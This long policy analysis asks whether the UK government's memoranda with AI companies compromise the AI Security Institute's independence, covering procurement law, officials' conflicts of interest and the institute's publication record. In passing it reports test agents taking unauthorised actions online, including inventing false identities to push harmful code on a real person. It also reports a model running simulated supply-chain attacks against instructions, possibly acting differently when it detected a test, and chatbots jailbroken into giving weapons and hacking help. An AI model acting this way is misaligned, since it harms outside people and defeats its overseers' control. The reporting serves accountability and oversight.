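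The conflict inside the department would remain, although the reorganisation of July 2026 changed it. Much of DSIT's work on industry went to the new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*. That somewhat separated the testers from the officials who seek investment. But the Cabinet Office helps govern the £500 million Sovereign AI Fund, which invests in British companies, and Narayan is a minister in both departments. The Cabinet Office also leads on AI adoption across the civil service, so the institute is still in the same department as people whose job is to get officials to use these products.

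Cavanaugh and Camilleri advise the institute not to lead the use of AI in public services, though their reason is that this would overstretch its technical staff. They also want the institute to help set the standards that British testing firms would have to meet for some government work. That would make good use of its expertise but also bring it closer to government purchasing.

Some individual jobs also combine the roles. According to the UK government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025), Leung would split her time between Downing Street and the institute, and as adviser would help to "unlock the benefits" of AI. Her two public duties could occasionally conflict, though this arrangement doesn't suggest that she had a private interest in any company.

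A personal conflict of interest is easier to deal with than an institutional one. In the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Onwurah wrote to Narayan about Matt Clifford, the chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds ambitious research. Clifford had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic and intended to stay on as chair, which she called "a clear conflict of interest". She asked whether some conflicts are too serious to manage by stepping back from particular decisions. Clifford could step back from such decisions or give up one of the posts, but the Cabinet Office can't step back from its own AI policy.

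Moving the institute to a department with no interest in AI would still leave both roles within one government. Ministers would still want investment from the companies and good relations with Washington. In its memorandum with the UK government, Google DeepMind commits to supporting a technology deal between Britain and the United States, partly through the work the memorandum describes, which includes giving the institute access to models. Kirkwood feared that Britain might trade away future AI legislation to please the Trump administration. A minister considering such a bargain could find a critical report on an American model inconvenient, whichever department the testers worked for.

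Handling some of this conflict is a government's job. Burnham chairs a new cabinet committee meant to unlock the opportunities of AI and manage its dangers, and elected ministers should weigh one against the other. They can only do that properly if the institute gives them findings that nobody has softened to protect a project.

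## What rules and checks keep the roles apart?

Britain has fairly strong rules to stop a company from winning a government contract unfairly, but much weaker ones to stop a contract, or the hope of one, from softening what the government's testers report about that company's models. The safeguards are in the memoranda, procurement law and the codes that officials work under. Parliament and the press provide a rough outside check.

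### What the disclaimers do

All four memoranda state that signing does not determine what the government will buy. These disclaimers have no more legal force than the rest of the memoranda. A rival that lost a contract to Anthropic could not sue over a breach of Anthropic's memorandum. It would have to rely on procurement law, which would apply in the same way without the disclaimer.

The disclaimers do help protect the government. They would make it hard for a company to argue later that a minister had promised it work, or for a competitor to argue that the memorandum was itself a contract awarded without competition. Officials can also point to them when a supplier expects favours.

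The short version in the Anthropic, Cohere and OpenAI memoranda covers only purchasing decisions, not how familiar officials can become with a company's product beforehand. Officials could judge every bid fairly and still prefer the product they already understand.

The longer version of the disclaimer, in the UK government's memorandum with Google DeepMind, rules out any advantage in "competitive processes". Departments can sometimes award a contract without a competition, and for those awards the memorandum states only that DSIT intends to follow the law. None of the four disclaimers mentions the institute, so none addresses the possibility that a purchase could affect one of its tests.

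### The duties in the Procurement Act

Public purchasing law is much firmer. Sections 81 to 83 of the Procurement Act set out duties on conflicts of interest, which took effect on 24 February 2025, eleven days after Kyle and Amodei signed the Anthropic memorandum. The duties apply to "covered" procurements, broadly those that are above a set value and not exempt under the Act.

Section 81 of the *Procurement Act 2023* requires a public body to take all reasonable steps to find any actual or potential conflict of interest in a purchase and keep it under review. The duty covers conflicts held by anyone acting for the body in the purchase, or by a minister acting in it. Anyone who influences the decision counts as acting in the purchase. The interest may be personal, professional or financial, including an indirect one.

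The UK government's *Guidance on Conflicts of Interest* (2024) covers a wide range of people, including special advisers, staff in ministers' private offices, outside experts and people on loan from private companies. The last group matters here because Google DeepMind's memorandum says the company may lend engineering expertise to departments.

Section 82 of the *Procurement Act 2023* requires a public body to take all reasonable steps to ensure that a conflict of interest does not give any supplier an unfair advantage or disadvantage. If a supplier still has an unfair advantage that nobody can remove, or refuses to take the steps the body thinks necessary, the body must exclude it. According to the guidance, exclusion used to be optional in such cases. In exceptional circumstances, a public body may still award a contract directly to an excluded supplier if it sees an overriding public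 interest in doing so.

Section 83 of the *Procurement Act 2023* requires a public body to prepare a written conflicts assessment before it publishes a notice inviting bids or announcing a direct award. The assessment must list the conflicts the body has found and what it is doing about them. If the body knows of circumstances likely to make a reasonable person wrongly believe that there is a conflict, the assessment must also include the steps the body will take to show that there isn't one.

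The GOV.UK assistant would be a good test of these duties, since a rival could suspect that DSIT's earlier talks with Anthropic had biased the choice. If the Act covered the contract, DSIT should have considered that suspicion before publishing its notice. But outsiders would probably never learn what it concluded. Under UK government guidance, a public body only has to confirm in its notices that it has prepared and revised the assessment, and can keep the assessment itself private.

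The guidance also suggests ways to reduce a conflict, mostly for individuals. A department can move an official with a conflict away from the decision, have more than one person mark the bids, or add an independent observer. Only one suggestion, giving all bidders the same information at the same time, really suits a company that has spent a year working with the buyer. Section 16 of the Act also requires public bodies to keep their early talks with suppliers from giving any of them an unfair advantage, but exploratory work under a memorandum, with no purchase yet in view, may not count as such talks.

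The conflict duties also do not apply to purchases below the threshold, although the guidance recommends following the same principles proportionately. DSIT's contract for access to models through OpenRouter was probably too small to trigger them. Free help can fall outside the duties too, as the untendered Google Cloud deal suggests. Signing a memorandum isn't a purchase, so the Act did not require DSIT to assess conflicts before it signed any of the four memoranda.

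The most important limit for the institute is in the guidance's definition of a conflict, which arises between the interests of a person acting in a procurement and "those of the procurement itself". If a tester at the institute helps a department choose between two AI assistants while hoping for early access to one supplier's next model, that hope is arguably a professional interest, and the department would have to deal with it.

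The same tester might later return to her normal job and write a report on the winning company's model. Her managers know that ministers want the new service to succeed. Unless her report influences a decision about the contract, she is not acting in a procurement, so the Act does not protect her from any pressure this creates.

### Google DeepMind's sentence on organisational conflicts

Of the four memoranda, only Google DeepMind's disclaims any intent to create an organisational conflict of interest in future procurements. Sections 81 to 83 of the Procurement Act do not use that term, but it is standard in American federal purchasing, and Google LLC of California signed the memorandum.

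The US government's rules on conflicts of interest are in the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Organizational and Consultant Conflicts of Interest*. Three federal agencies proposed rewriting them in January 2025. The Federal Register's *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2025), which contains the proposal, defines the three usual kinds of conflict. The older rules were still in place in March 2026.

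*Biased ground rules* arise when a company, while working on one government contract, influences the requirements or selection criteria for another. It could then skew the later competition in its own favour, even without meaning to. *Unequal access to information* arises when a company has information from the government that its competitors lack and that could help it win. *Impaired objectivity* arises when a company has a financial or other interest that gives it a reason to give the government biased advice.

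All three kinds of conflict of interest could occur under the Google DeepMind memorandum. The ground rules would be biased if the company's engineers helped the Incubator for AI plan a tool for civil servants and a department then invited bids for a tool with features that happened to suit Gemini. Access to information would be unequal if Google DeepMind learned from its work on national cyber resilience what the government planned to buy. The company is also supposed to exchange technical information with the AI Security Institute on emerging security risks. If officials relied on its view of those risks to decide which products were safe to buy, its objectivity would be in question, because it sells one of the products.

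In each of these examples the partnership could distort a purchase, and the sentence in the memorandum addresses that danger. It does not cover the reverse case, in which a purchase distorts how the institute reports its research. If a department has already bought Gemini and the institute then finds a serious flaw in it, officials may want to delay or tone down the report. They could do this without departing from anything DSIT and Google DeepMind wrote, because no future procurement is involved.

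Impaired objectivity still describes the institute's problem well. An American agency would worry if a firm it hired to evaluate a product had a financial stake in the result. In Britain, the evaluator is part of the government that has adopted the product. American rules wouldn't solve this either, because they mainly cover contractors and leave out an agency's own interest in its suppliers.

The sentence is also weaker than the American rules on organisational conflicts of interest, because it records an absence of intent but provides no procedure. Under the American proposal, bidders would have to disclose possible conflicts, and a plan for reducing them would become part of the contract. Officials could require a firewall to keep sensitive information away from the company's bidding team, or bar the company from certain future contracts for a fixed time. The memorandum includes none of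 these measures. Because it is not binding, a court is unlikely to rule on what "organisational conflict of interest" means in it.

Under the US Federal Register text, however, a company does not have an unfair advantage merely because it has worked for the government before, and officials need hard facts to find a conflict. They could also accept a risk of impaired objectivity if the benefits of hiring the company outweighed it. By that standard, Google DeepMind's familiarity with British departments would not alone disqualify it.

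### The codes that officials work under

Staff at the institute are civil servants, so the Civil Service Code requires them to base their advice on evidence and not to ignore inconvenient facts. This requirement is probably the most direct protection for the institute's assessments, because it applies whether or not a purchase is involved. A manager who told a tester to leave out an embarrassing result would be asking the tester to break the code.

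The same code forbids civil servants from disclosing official information without authority. A tester can insist that an internal report be accurate, but has no right to publish it if someone more senior refuses. The code therefore does more to keep ministers accurately informed of the institute's findings than to inform the public.

The government's procurement guidance mentions wider legal limits, including judicial review, in which a court can overturn a decision for bias or the appearance of bias. Judicial review is useful when a public body grants or refuses something. The institute does neither, so an outsider who suspected it of softening a report would have trouble finding a decision to challenge.

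Other rules apply when people leave government for a company. The UK government's *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* covers the former prime minister's job with Anthropic, which the institute he created now tests. Official advisers noted that 14 months had passed since he last had access to official information, and that the Cabinet Office knew of nothing specific that would give Anthropic an unfair advantage. They still saw "a reasonable concern" that the appointment might appear to offer unfair access and influence. Sunak had confirmed that he would not advise the company on particular British policies.

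Lord Booth-Smith, Sunak's former chief of staff, also joined Anthropic, to work on its external affairs in Europe. The UK government's *Advice Letter Liam Booth Smith External Affairs Anthropic* warns that the company could benefit unfairly from contacts he made in government. The letter cites the 2025 memorandum, so the advisers evidently considered the company's dealings with the state. But this kind of advice covers what one person may do in a new job, not how his former department deals with his new employer.

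The institute's own rules are harder to assess. The Star reported that the institute keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain companies and government agencies. The institute says some results are too sensitive to publish, but that explanation leaves unclear who decides, how long a result may stay secret and whether a minister can intervene. It is also unclear whether the institute has a written policy on these points, or a conflict-of-interest policy that goes beyond the general civil service rules.

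### Hogarth, Leung and Clifford

Personal conflicts get far more attention, and the government has tried several ways of handling them.

Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, dealt with his financial interest in Anthropic by selling his stake. He told the New York Times that the choice was "expensive" and, because he had a mortgage, "wasn't a trivial decision at all". Selling removes a financial interest most completely, because afterwards he gained nothing from good news about the company. He sold the stake after he had joined, but the published account doesn't give the length of the delay.

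Jade Leung's case involved no known shareholding. She worked both at the institute and as the prime minister's adviser until September 2026. According to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), she gave up both jobs for personal reasons. She became the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution.

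In the same announcement, Narayan thanked her for building the institute and for "establishing AI Growth Zones across the UK". The same official had therefore helped to run the body that tests AI models and to attract the data centres that AI companies use. Nothing suggests that this affected a test. Ordinary conflict-of-interest rules were unlikely to cover this overlap, because they deal with private interests and both of her jobs were public. Her new posts focus on security, which reduces the overlap, but the government did not present the change as a way to separate the roles.

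Matt Clifford's appointment was a harder test of the rules. Clifford wrote the AI Opportunities Action Plan and helped create the taskforce that became the institute. When he became the prime minister's AI adviser in January 2025, he was also a technology investor and chair of the research funder ARIA. Clark (2025) told Parliament in *Matt Clifford* that Clifford had declared his outside interests and agreed measures to deal with any conflict. The UK government published these measures. One required him to declare any interest, his own or his close family's, that might even appear to conflict with his public duties.

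The next conflict came in summer 2026, when officials learned on 31 July that Clifford intended to join Anthropic as managing director of international affairs, dealing with governments outside North America. They assessed whether he could stay at ARIA, and in August the department's most senior official agreed safeguards. Clifford would step back from decisions that might benefit Anthropic and would not use ARIA's information to help the company.

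The conflict was more than theoretical because ARIA was an Anthropic customer. The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*, citing the technology publication Sifted, reported that the agency held commercial licences with Anthropic and other AI suppliers. Anthropic said Clifford had no part in the commercial discussions and could not see them. Nobody has accused him of acting improperly.

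Anthropic and Clifford announced his new job on 2 September. Two days later Onwurah wrote to Narayan for the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asking, among other things, what assessment officials had made and how they would stop valuable information from leaking. On 6 September Clifford decided to resign as Aria chair. He wrote that he did not want his new job to become a distraction, while the Guardian reported that pressure from MPs had forced him out. Onwurah still said that questions remained, according to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026).

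The government replied on 18 September. The science minister, McDonald (2026), explained how officials had reached their August decision and set out tighter rules for the two months until Clifford's departure on 6 November. ARIA would make no partnership agreements with Anthropic during that time, and would report to the department every two weeks on how it was using the safeguards. Clifford also had to make sure his position did not support Anthropic's interests, fundraising or public profile.

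McDonald did not answer Onwurah's question about whether some conflicts are too serious for stepping back to be enough. He defended the safeguards, but asked officials to look at how the new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade could handle conflicts better. The case suggests that outside pressure can work, since the arrangement lasted less than a week after it became public, but it also raises doubts about the department's earlier decision to approve it privately.

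Under the rule about Anthropic's public profile, the government treated it as a conflict of interest for Clifford, the chair of a research funder, to use his position to promote a supplier. Yet Kyle, the cabinet minister whose department tests Anthropic's models, endorsed the company when he announced its memorandum. Anthropic was also paying Clifford, whereas Kyle was carrying out government policy, which made his endorsement legitimate. But a tester in his department would still have felt pressure from it.

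### What outsiders have asked about

Many people have criticised the memoranda, but few were worried about the institute. MPs, campaigners and academics who criticised the OpenAI memorandum in July 2025 mostly objected to its lack of detail, the use of public data and Britain's dependence on large technology companies.

According to Computing, Onwurah wanted the government to be open about which public data OpenAI could use for training, and to assure people that the data would stay in Britain under British law. She also feared that the government would trust a supplier's technology too readily, and mentioned the Horizon scandal, in which faulty accounting software led to the wrongful prosecution of hundreds of people who ran post offices. Martha Dark of Foxglove said public data would be of "enormous commercial value" to OpenAI. Wayne Holmes, who studies AI in education at University College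 London, told The Register that signing a memorandum with an AI company was "just crazy".

City AM's *Labour's OpenAI deal lacks transparency*, which came closest to discussing testing, reported that civil-liberties groups saw a risk of the deal bypassing independent bodies such as the institute. The groups feared that departments would adopt OpenAI's products without involving the institute. A conflict of interest is a different concern because it could affect the institute's work even if departments always consulted it.

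Narayan denied that OpenAI would get public data and told Parliament in September 2025 that the data protection regulator could investigate and take enforcement action if anyone misused personal data. These were reasonable replies to the complaints about data, but critics had hardly mentioned the institute's independence, so ministers didn't have to defend it.

In 2026 the argument turned to dependence on large technology companies. After a Commons debate in March, Onwurah asked Narayan to confirm that Britain did not treat these companies like sovereign states. Computer Weekly's *Science, Innovation and Technology committee chair questions UK’s tech sovereignty approach* (2026) reported his reply of 15 April that they were private companies subject to British law and independent regulators. He did not say whether the government would monitor how far public services rely on foreign cloud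 computing. His answer also offers limited reassurance about the most advanced models, because the body that tests them is neither independent of government nor a regulator.

Onwurah's Science, Innovation and Technology Committee went further in a report on science diplomacy that July. *Government must set out strategy to achieve sovereign AI capabilities* describes the government's approach to international science and technology agreements as "opportunistic" and warns that Britain risks "substituting activity for strategy". The committee wanted partnerships to come with plans for delivering them. It was discussing international agreements in general, but the criticism would apply well to the four memoranda.

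A second Commons committee took up AI safety that autumn. According to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), MPs heard on 13 October from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns. They then questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, partly about how the companies work with the institute. The institute appeared last, alongside senior officials. Five weeks earlier, the committee's chair had complained that he could not get a meeting with the institute.

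The report that followed, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), has sections on ten gaps in British safeguards, including independent verification of safety claims and protection for whistleblowers. None of the ten headings refers to the state's commercial interest in the companies it tests. This may be because MPs see weak powers as the bigger problem, and they have a good case, since even an impartial tester can do little without a model to test.

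Parliamentary questions have produced the fullest official statements about the memoranda, but ministers will not discuss individual tests. Freedom of information requests are also limited, because the law lets departments withhold material that would harm commercial interests or national security.

Such requests work better for personal interests. One asked how many conflicts officials had found in the interests Clifford declared before leading the work on the AI Opportunities Action Plan. The UK government replied that it held no total but released his appointment letter, so even this requester learned more about the safeguards than about the conflicts.

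It is unclear whether the National Audit Office, which audits government spending, has looked at the memoranda. They commit no money, so auditors would probably have to start from the contracts that followed. An audit of those contracts could show whether a supplier had won unfairly, but the auditors would need the institute's unpublished results and earlier drafts to tell whether a contract had influenced a test.

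### Safeguards and the risks they address

| Safeguard | Does it protect purchases from favouritism? | Does it protect assessments from commercial pressure? |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement disclaimers | A little; they state an intention | No |
| Procurement Act, sections 81 to 83 | Yes, for covered contracts | Only if the assessment influences a purchase |
| Google DeepMind's sentence on organisational conflicts | A little; future purchases only | No |
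| Civil Service Code | Yes, it requires impartial conduct | Yes inside government, but it gives no right to publish |
| Rules on jobs after government | Partly; they limit the use of contacts and inside information | Very little |
| Declaring interests, selling shares, stepping back | Yes, for private interests | Yes for private interests, but not for a department's own |
| MPs, journalists and information requests | Partly, once a deal is public | A little, because many results stay secret |

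## Have commercial ties affected what the institute finds or publishes?

No public evidence shows that commercial ties have changed the AI Security Institute's findings or kept any from being published. In 2026 the institute published damaging findings about Anthropic's and OpenAI's models while both companies were working with government departments, so it is unlikely that anyone suppresses all bad news about partners. Subtler influence, such as softened wording or a skipped test, is much harder to rule out because the institute keeps many of its results private.

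### What would count as evidence

The best evidence of influence would be two versions of the same report. If a manager cut the description of a serious fault in Claude from a first draft because the GOV.UK assistant was about to launch, comparing the drafts would show the change. Staff testimony about such pressure would be nearly as useful, especially if several people gave the same account.

Outsiders have to look for patterns in what the institute publishes. They could check whether it takes longer to report on companies that have deals with the government, describes their faults in milder words, or stays silent about their models while criticising companies without deals. Any of these patterns could have an innocent cause. The institute may delay a report to give a company time to repair a fault, or write more about one developer because that developer's models are more dangerous.

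A harsh report on a partner company is evidence against commercial influence. That evidence is strongest when the institute could easily have withheld the finding and the company or ministers stood to lose from its publication.

### Reports on hacking ability

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Six days later the institute (AISI) published its own results. According to The Star, AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access to the model for safety testing.

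AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes tests of how well the model could carry out cyber attacks. The model succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also ran a simulated attack on a company network that would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Because the simulated network had no active defenders, the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one.

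The institute's report on Mythos is weak evidence of independence, because a finding that a model is dangerous can also make its developer look good. Anthropic was already publicly claiming that Mythos was exceptionally good at finding security flaws. *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, a 2026 post by the software developer Simon Willison, described the institute's work as independent analysis that "backs up Anthropic's claims". Others thought the company was exaggerating, according to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI. The institute, a government body, had in effect taken Anthropic's side in that dispute, though probably only because its test results supported the company's claims.

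The institute's next report on a single model, published within about three weeks, covered OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and helped the sceptics by making Anthropic's Mythos Preview look less exceptional. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives GPT-5.5's success rate on the hardest tasks as 71.4%, against 68.6% for Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 also finished the simulated network attack in 2 of 10 attempts. The two models were therefore roughly level. The government had memoranda with both companies, and good publicity for one is often bad publicity for the other, so an official who wanted to please both would have had no clear reason to prefer either result.

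The institute published another such report on 1 December. It had spent five months building its hardest simulated network and expected no model released in 2026 to break in, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. It wanted to see how models coped with stronger defences and no deliberately planted weakness. Mathur reported in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

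The institute did not overstate the result. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists many caveats, including that the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, that no human defenders were watching the network, and that a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than the testers intended. Still, a company that sells AI for difficult technical work has little reason to object to the headline that its model beat the British government's hardest test.

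### Reports on misbehaviour

Reports that a model ignored its limits are better evidence on this question, because companies don't advertise that behaviour in their agents. The institute published two such reports in late summer 2026.

The first, AISI's *Incident Report*, came out in August and described a test that went wrong in late July. The institute was comparing a new simulated network with an older one, using seven models in 122 runs. In 10 of them, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the live internet. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent invented false identities to persuade a real person to accept harmful code. The person refused, and the institute found no resulting harm.

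Both of Sol's actions came from one run, so the other nine runs must have involved Mythos 5. That is about a fifth of Mythos 5's 43 runs, compared with 1 of Sol's 35. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained line of activity, so these figures are a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 would behave this way elsewhere.

AISI openly acknowledged its own mistakes. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and had not reconsidered the risk quickly enough as models improved. In some runs, a faulty instruction made the task appear impossible to finish within the agent's limits. Nobody monitored the agents as they worked. Willison found the behaviour "entirely unsurprising" given the open internet access and the disabled safeguards. OpenAI also pointed out in its own account that the agents had no explicit instructions about how they could use the internet.

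An outside critic with no known stake in the matter blamed the test design more bluntly than the institute did, which is some evidence against reading the institute's caveats as an attempt to protect Anthropic. The report also shows that the institute was willing to name both companies and say which model had behaved worse. In October the institute published a further study of why Mythos 5 had acted as it did. A stronger reason for caution than the caveats is that the institute could hardly have hidden the incident, because GitHub, the website where the agent had tried to place its code, had to help clean up, and members of the public had already seen some of the activity. The report therefore doesn't show what the institute would do with an embarrassing result that only it and the developer knew about.

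The September report is the strongest evidence that commercial ties have not influenced the institute. It tested whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra would behave similarly in a simulation, where it could do no harm. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), the older GPT-5.5 never completed an unauthorised attack, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs and Astra in 29.2%. Astra occasionally broke the limits even after the institute made them clearer.

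The institute warned that Astra may have behaved differently because it detected that it was in a simulation. The institute had also disabled the filters that OpenAI uses to block such attacks. But the comparison between the models still reflected badly on OpenAI, since its newest product had behaved worse than its predecessors. Other evidence was more favourable to the company. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* cites a simulation of 54,218 tasks that produced 34 serious warnings about Astra and 73 about Sol. The institute published its results even though its tests were narrower.

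It also published them at an awkward time, on 28 September, four days after news of the White House request to OpenAI and Anthropic and while OpenAI's British data centres were still paused. The institute's access and a large investment were therefore both in doubt, and no outside party had forced it to publish the finding. If officials routinely suppressed bad news to please a company, they would have had an obvious reason to delay this report.

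### The letter to the prime minister

The institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), gave Burnham a broader warning on 29 November in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. They wrote that "current safety techniques have significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. They saw no reliable evidence that those techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. They also believed, while stressing their uncertainty, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it.

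That is an unfavourable judgement on work that all the leading developers rely on. It is also at odds with the reassurance ministers offer when they announce partnerships. An assistant for jobseekers does not need the same protections as a system that designs its own successor, but a government promoting AI would still prefer to hear that the industry's safety methods work.

The companies had less reason to dislike the letter than one might expect, because it criticised the state of the science and agreed with what at least one partner was already saying. On the day it came out, Amodei said Anthropic was delaying the next stage of work on its latest model by six weeks to strengthen its safety, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, an Associated Press report. The letter clashed much more directly with the White House, since President Trump had dismissed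 the idea of international guardrails.

The letter also shows how much the institute depends on the companies for information. Inc. Russia, a business publication, reported that the directors drew on three years of the institute's own research and on data from OpenAI, Anthropic and independent research organisations. The directors acknowledged that many of the figures were the developers' internal estimates. One example is Anthropic's estimate that Claude did most of the work in 26% of its research tasks in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. A company could influence the institute's conclusions by choosing which data to share, even if no official softened the findings.

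According to the same account, the directors wrote that developers currently decide for themselves how much danger is acceptable, and that outsiders often cannot check whether developers keep to their own limits. The institute planned to respond with draft voluntary standards, and it has no power to impose anything stronger.

The letter, which Burnham asked the institute to publish, supported his campaign for an international agreement on AI. He had also seen the results of the December hacking test before he spoke, according to *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, a report by the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber. By late 2026, then, an alarming finding could help the prime minister. His office was therefore less likely to want such findings suppressed, but it also had a political reason to want them published. Neither the letter nor the December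 report can show how the institute behaves when Downing Street would prefer that a finding not be published.

### What the public cannot see

The institute usually tells the developer about a weakness before anyone else. It does not publish a list of the tests it has run, so nobody outside the institute can calculate what share of its findings become public, however many reports it publishes.

For safety reasons, the New York Times article about the institute did not name the chatbot that gave testers instructions for making anthrax. It did name OpenAI's newest version of ChatGPT, which the team had tricked into giving hacking tips after about six hours. Leaving out the first chatbot's name was sensible, but readers cannot tell whether the company that made it also sells AI to the government.

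The institute's first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, combined two years of tests. Every system tested was vulnerable to some form of bypass, and protection varied across companies, but the headline findings did not say which companies were weaker. Ministers summarised the report in DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, which mentioned the vulnerabilities and the variation in the first half of a sentence that ended with "huge strides are being made". The progress was real, since on one measure the time needed to defeat a model's safeguards had grown about 40-fold. But a department buying these products would naturally choose that emphasis, which affected how the findings were presented but did not change them.

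The published reports are also selective in what they cover. Judging by the titles and summaries on AISI's blog up to 26 October 2026, its reports on partners' named models since the first memorandum are about hacking or models acting against instructions. None is about whether a particular partner's model helps people make biological weapons, although the institute tests for this. Publishing such results could help an attacker, but without them the public knows least about the area in which a bad result might harm a company most.

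A gap of more than 11 months in the institute's blog is more suspicious. The institute published full evaluations of a Claude model and OpenAI's o1 in November and December 2024, but no later blog title or summary named a partner's model until 26 November 2025. The government signed all the memoranda except Google DeepMind's during that gap.

The gap is still poor evidence that the memoranda stopped the institute from publishing. It began eight weeks before Anthropic signed its memorandum, and the two earlier evaluations were joint projects with an American institute that came under a new administration in January 2025. The British institute also reported on partners in other ways during the gap, such as in a September 2025 post on safeguards that described work with Anthropic and OpenAI. The gap ended while the memoranda were in force, when the institute published a report on whether three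 Claude models were behaving as intended.

The timing of individual reports is equally hard to interpret. The institute took six days to publish the Mythos Preview results that supported Anthropic's claims. It published the findings that embarrassed OpenAI 25 days after the date of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the model's release. The gap could reflect favouritism, but it could also reflect the work involved, since checking why an agent broke its instructions means reading long records of what it did, which takes longer than counting how many exercises a model solved.

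### Companies without memoranda

If the government's deals protected companies from criticism, the institute should be more critical of companies without deals. For each company, the table counts posts on the institute's blog whose title or summary names one of the company's models and reports on tests of it. It also counts the August incident report once for Anthropic and once for OpenAI. It excludes the December 2026 report on OpenAI's models, which came after the period covered.

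| Company | Memorandum | Posts before signing | Posts after signing, to 26 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | February 2025 | 1 | 4 |
| OpenAI | July 2025 | 1 | 3 |
| Google DeepMind | December 2025 | 0 | 0 |
| Cohere | June 2025 | 0 | 0 |
| Meta | None | 0 in total | Not applicable |
| xAI | None | 0 in total | Not applicable |
| Chinese open-weight developers | None | 2 in total | Not applicable |

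The institute may have tested a company's models even if the table shows a zero. Ministers have refused to discuss its work on xAI's Grok, and it worked with Google DeepMind for about two years before the memorandum. The Star reported that the institute had found major safety gaps in Google's Gemini, but the table omits them because the blog has no separate post about them.

The institute has published the most about Anthropic and OpenAI, which signed memoranda, and nothing of this kind about Meta or xAI, which did not. One would expect the opposite if memoranda discouraged the institute from publishing about the companies that signed them. The most likely explanation is that Anthropic and OpenAI gave the institute early access to models that were unusually good at hacking, so it had more to report.

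The institute has published no separate report on a Gemini model, despite Google's large commercial presence in Britain. The government's memorandum with Google cannot have started this gap, which predates it, but earlier commercial interests could have contributed. Other possible reasons are confidentiality terms or a decision that other companies' models were more urgent.

The two posts about Chinese models do not look especially harsh. In July 2026 the institute found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were about as good at hacking as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. A joint assessment with the American testing body found that another Chinese model, Kimi K3, trailed the leading American models. That finding might please American companies, but the institute had also reported that the gap was closing, which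 is less welcome news for a company selling access to a closed model.

These comparisons mostly concern ability, so they don't show whether the institute judges similar misconduct equally. A fairer test would be to run a Chinese agent and a Claude agent through the same simulation and compare how the institute described any unauthorised actions. The July evaluation used seven models, but the two that took unauthorised actions both came from companies with memoranda.

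### Criticism from staff, researchers and MPs

No current or former member of the institute's staff appears to have said publicly that a commercial deal changed a report. Their silence is only weak evidence that none did, because civil servants need permission to disclose official information, and a tester who hopes to work for an AI company later has another reason to keep quiet. Former OpenAI and Anthropic staff have criticised those companies in public, but they would not necessarily know about pressure inside the British government.

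Researchers and MPs have mostly raised other problems. Willison criticised the design of the July test. In September Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, complained about the wait for a meeting with the institute. That month Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked the government whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still enough after OpenAI agents broke into another company's systems. In October *The UK's AI Security Institute*, a PoliticsHome article (Taylor, 2026), described the institute as "treading a delicate path" between its dealings abroad and growing calls for regulation. These are good reasons to question the institute's openness and powers, but none is an allegation that it changed a finding for a customer or an investor.

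### A study that could settle more

A researcher could start with a complete list of the institute's assessments, including the unpublished ones. For each, the researcher would record the company, the dates of completion and any publication, and how serious the findings were. People who didn't know which company had made the model would score both the seriousness of the findings and the wording of any published version, to see whether the two matched.

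The researcher would then compare each company's results before and after its memorandum. Companies without a memorandum would serve as a control, since something else might have changed for every company at the same time. If the institute became slower to publish about OpenAI after July 2025 but not about Meta, the memorandum would be a more plausible cause. Nobody appears to have published such a study, and outsiders could not do it properly because they don't have the list of assessments.

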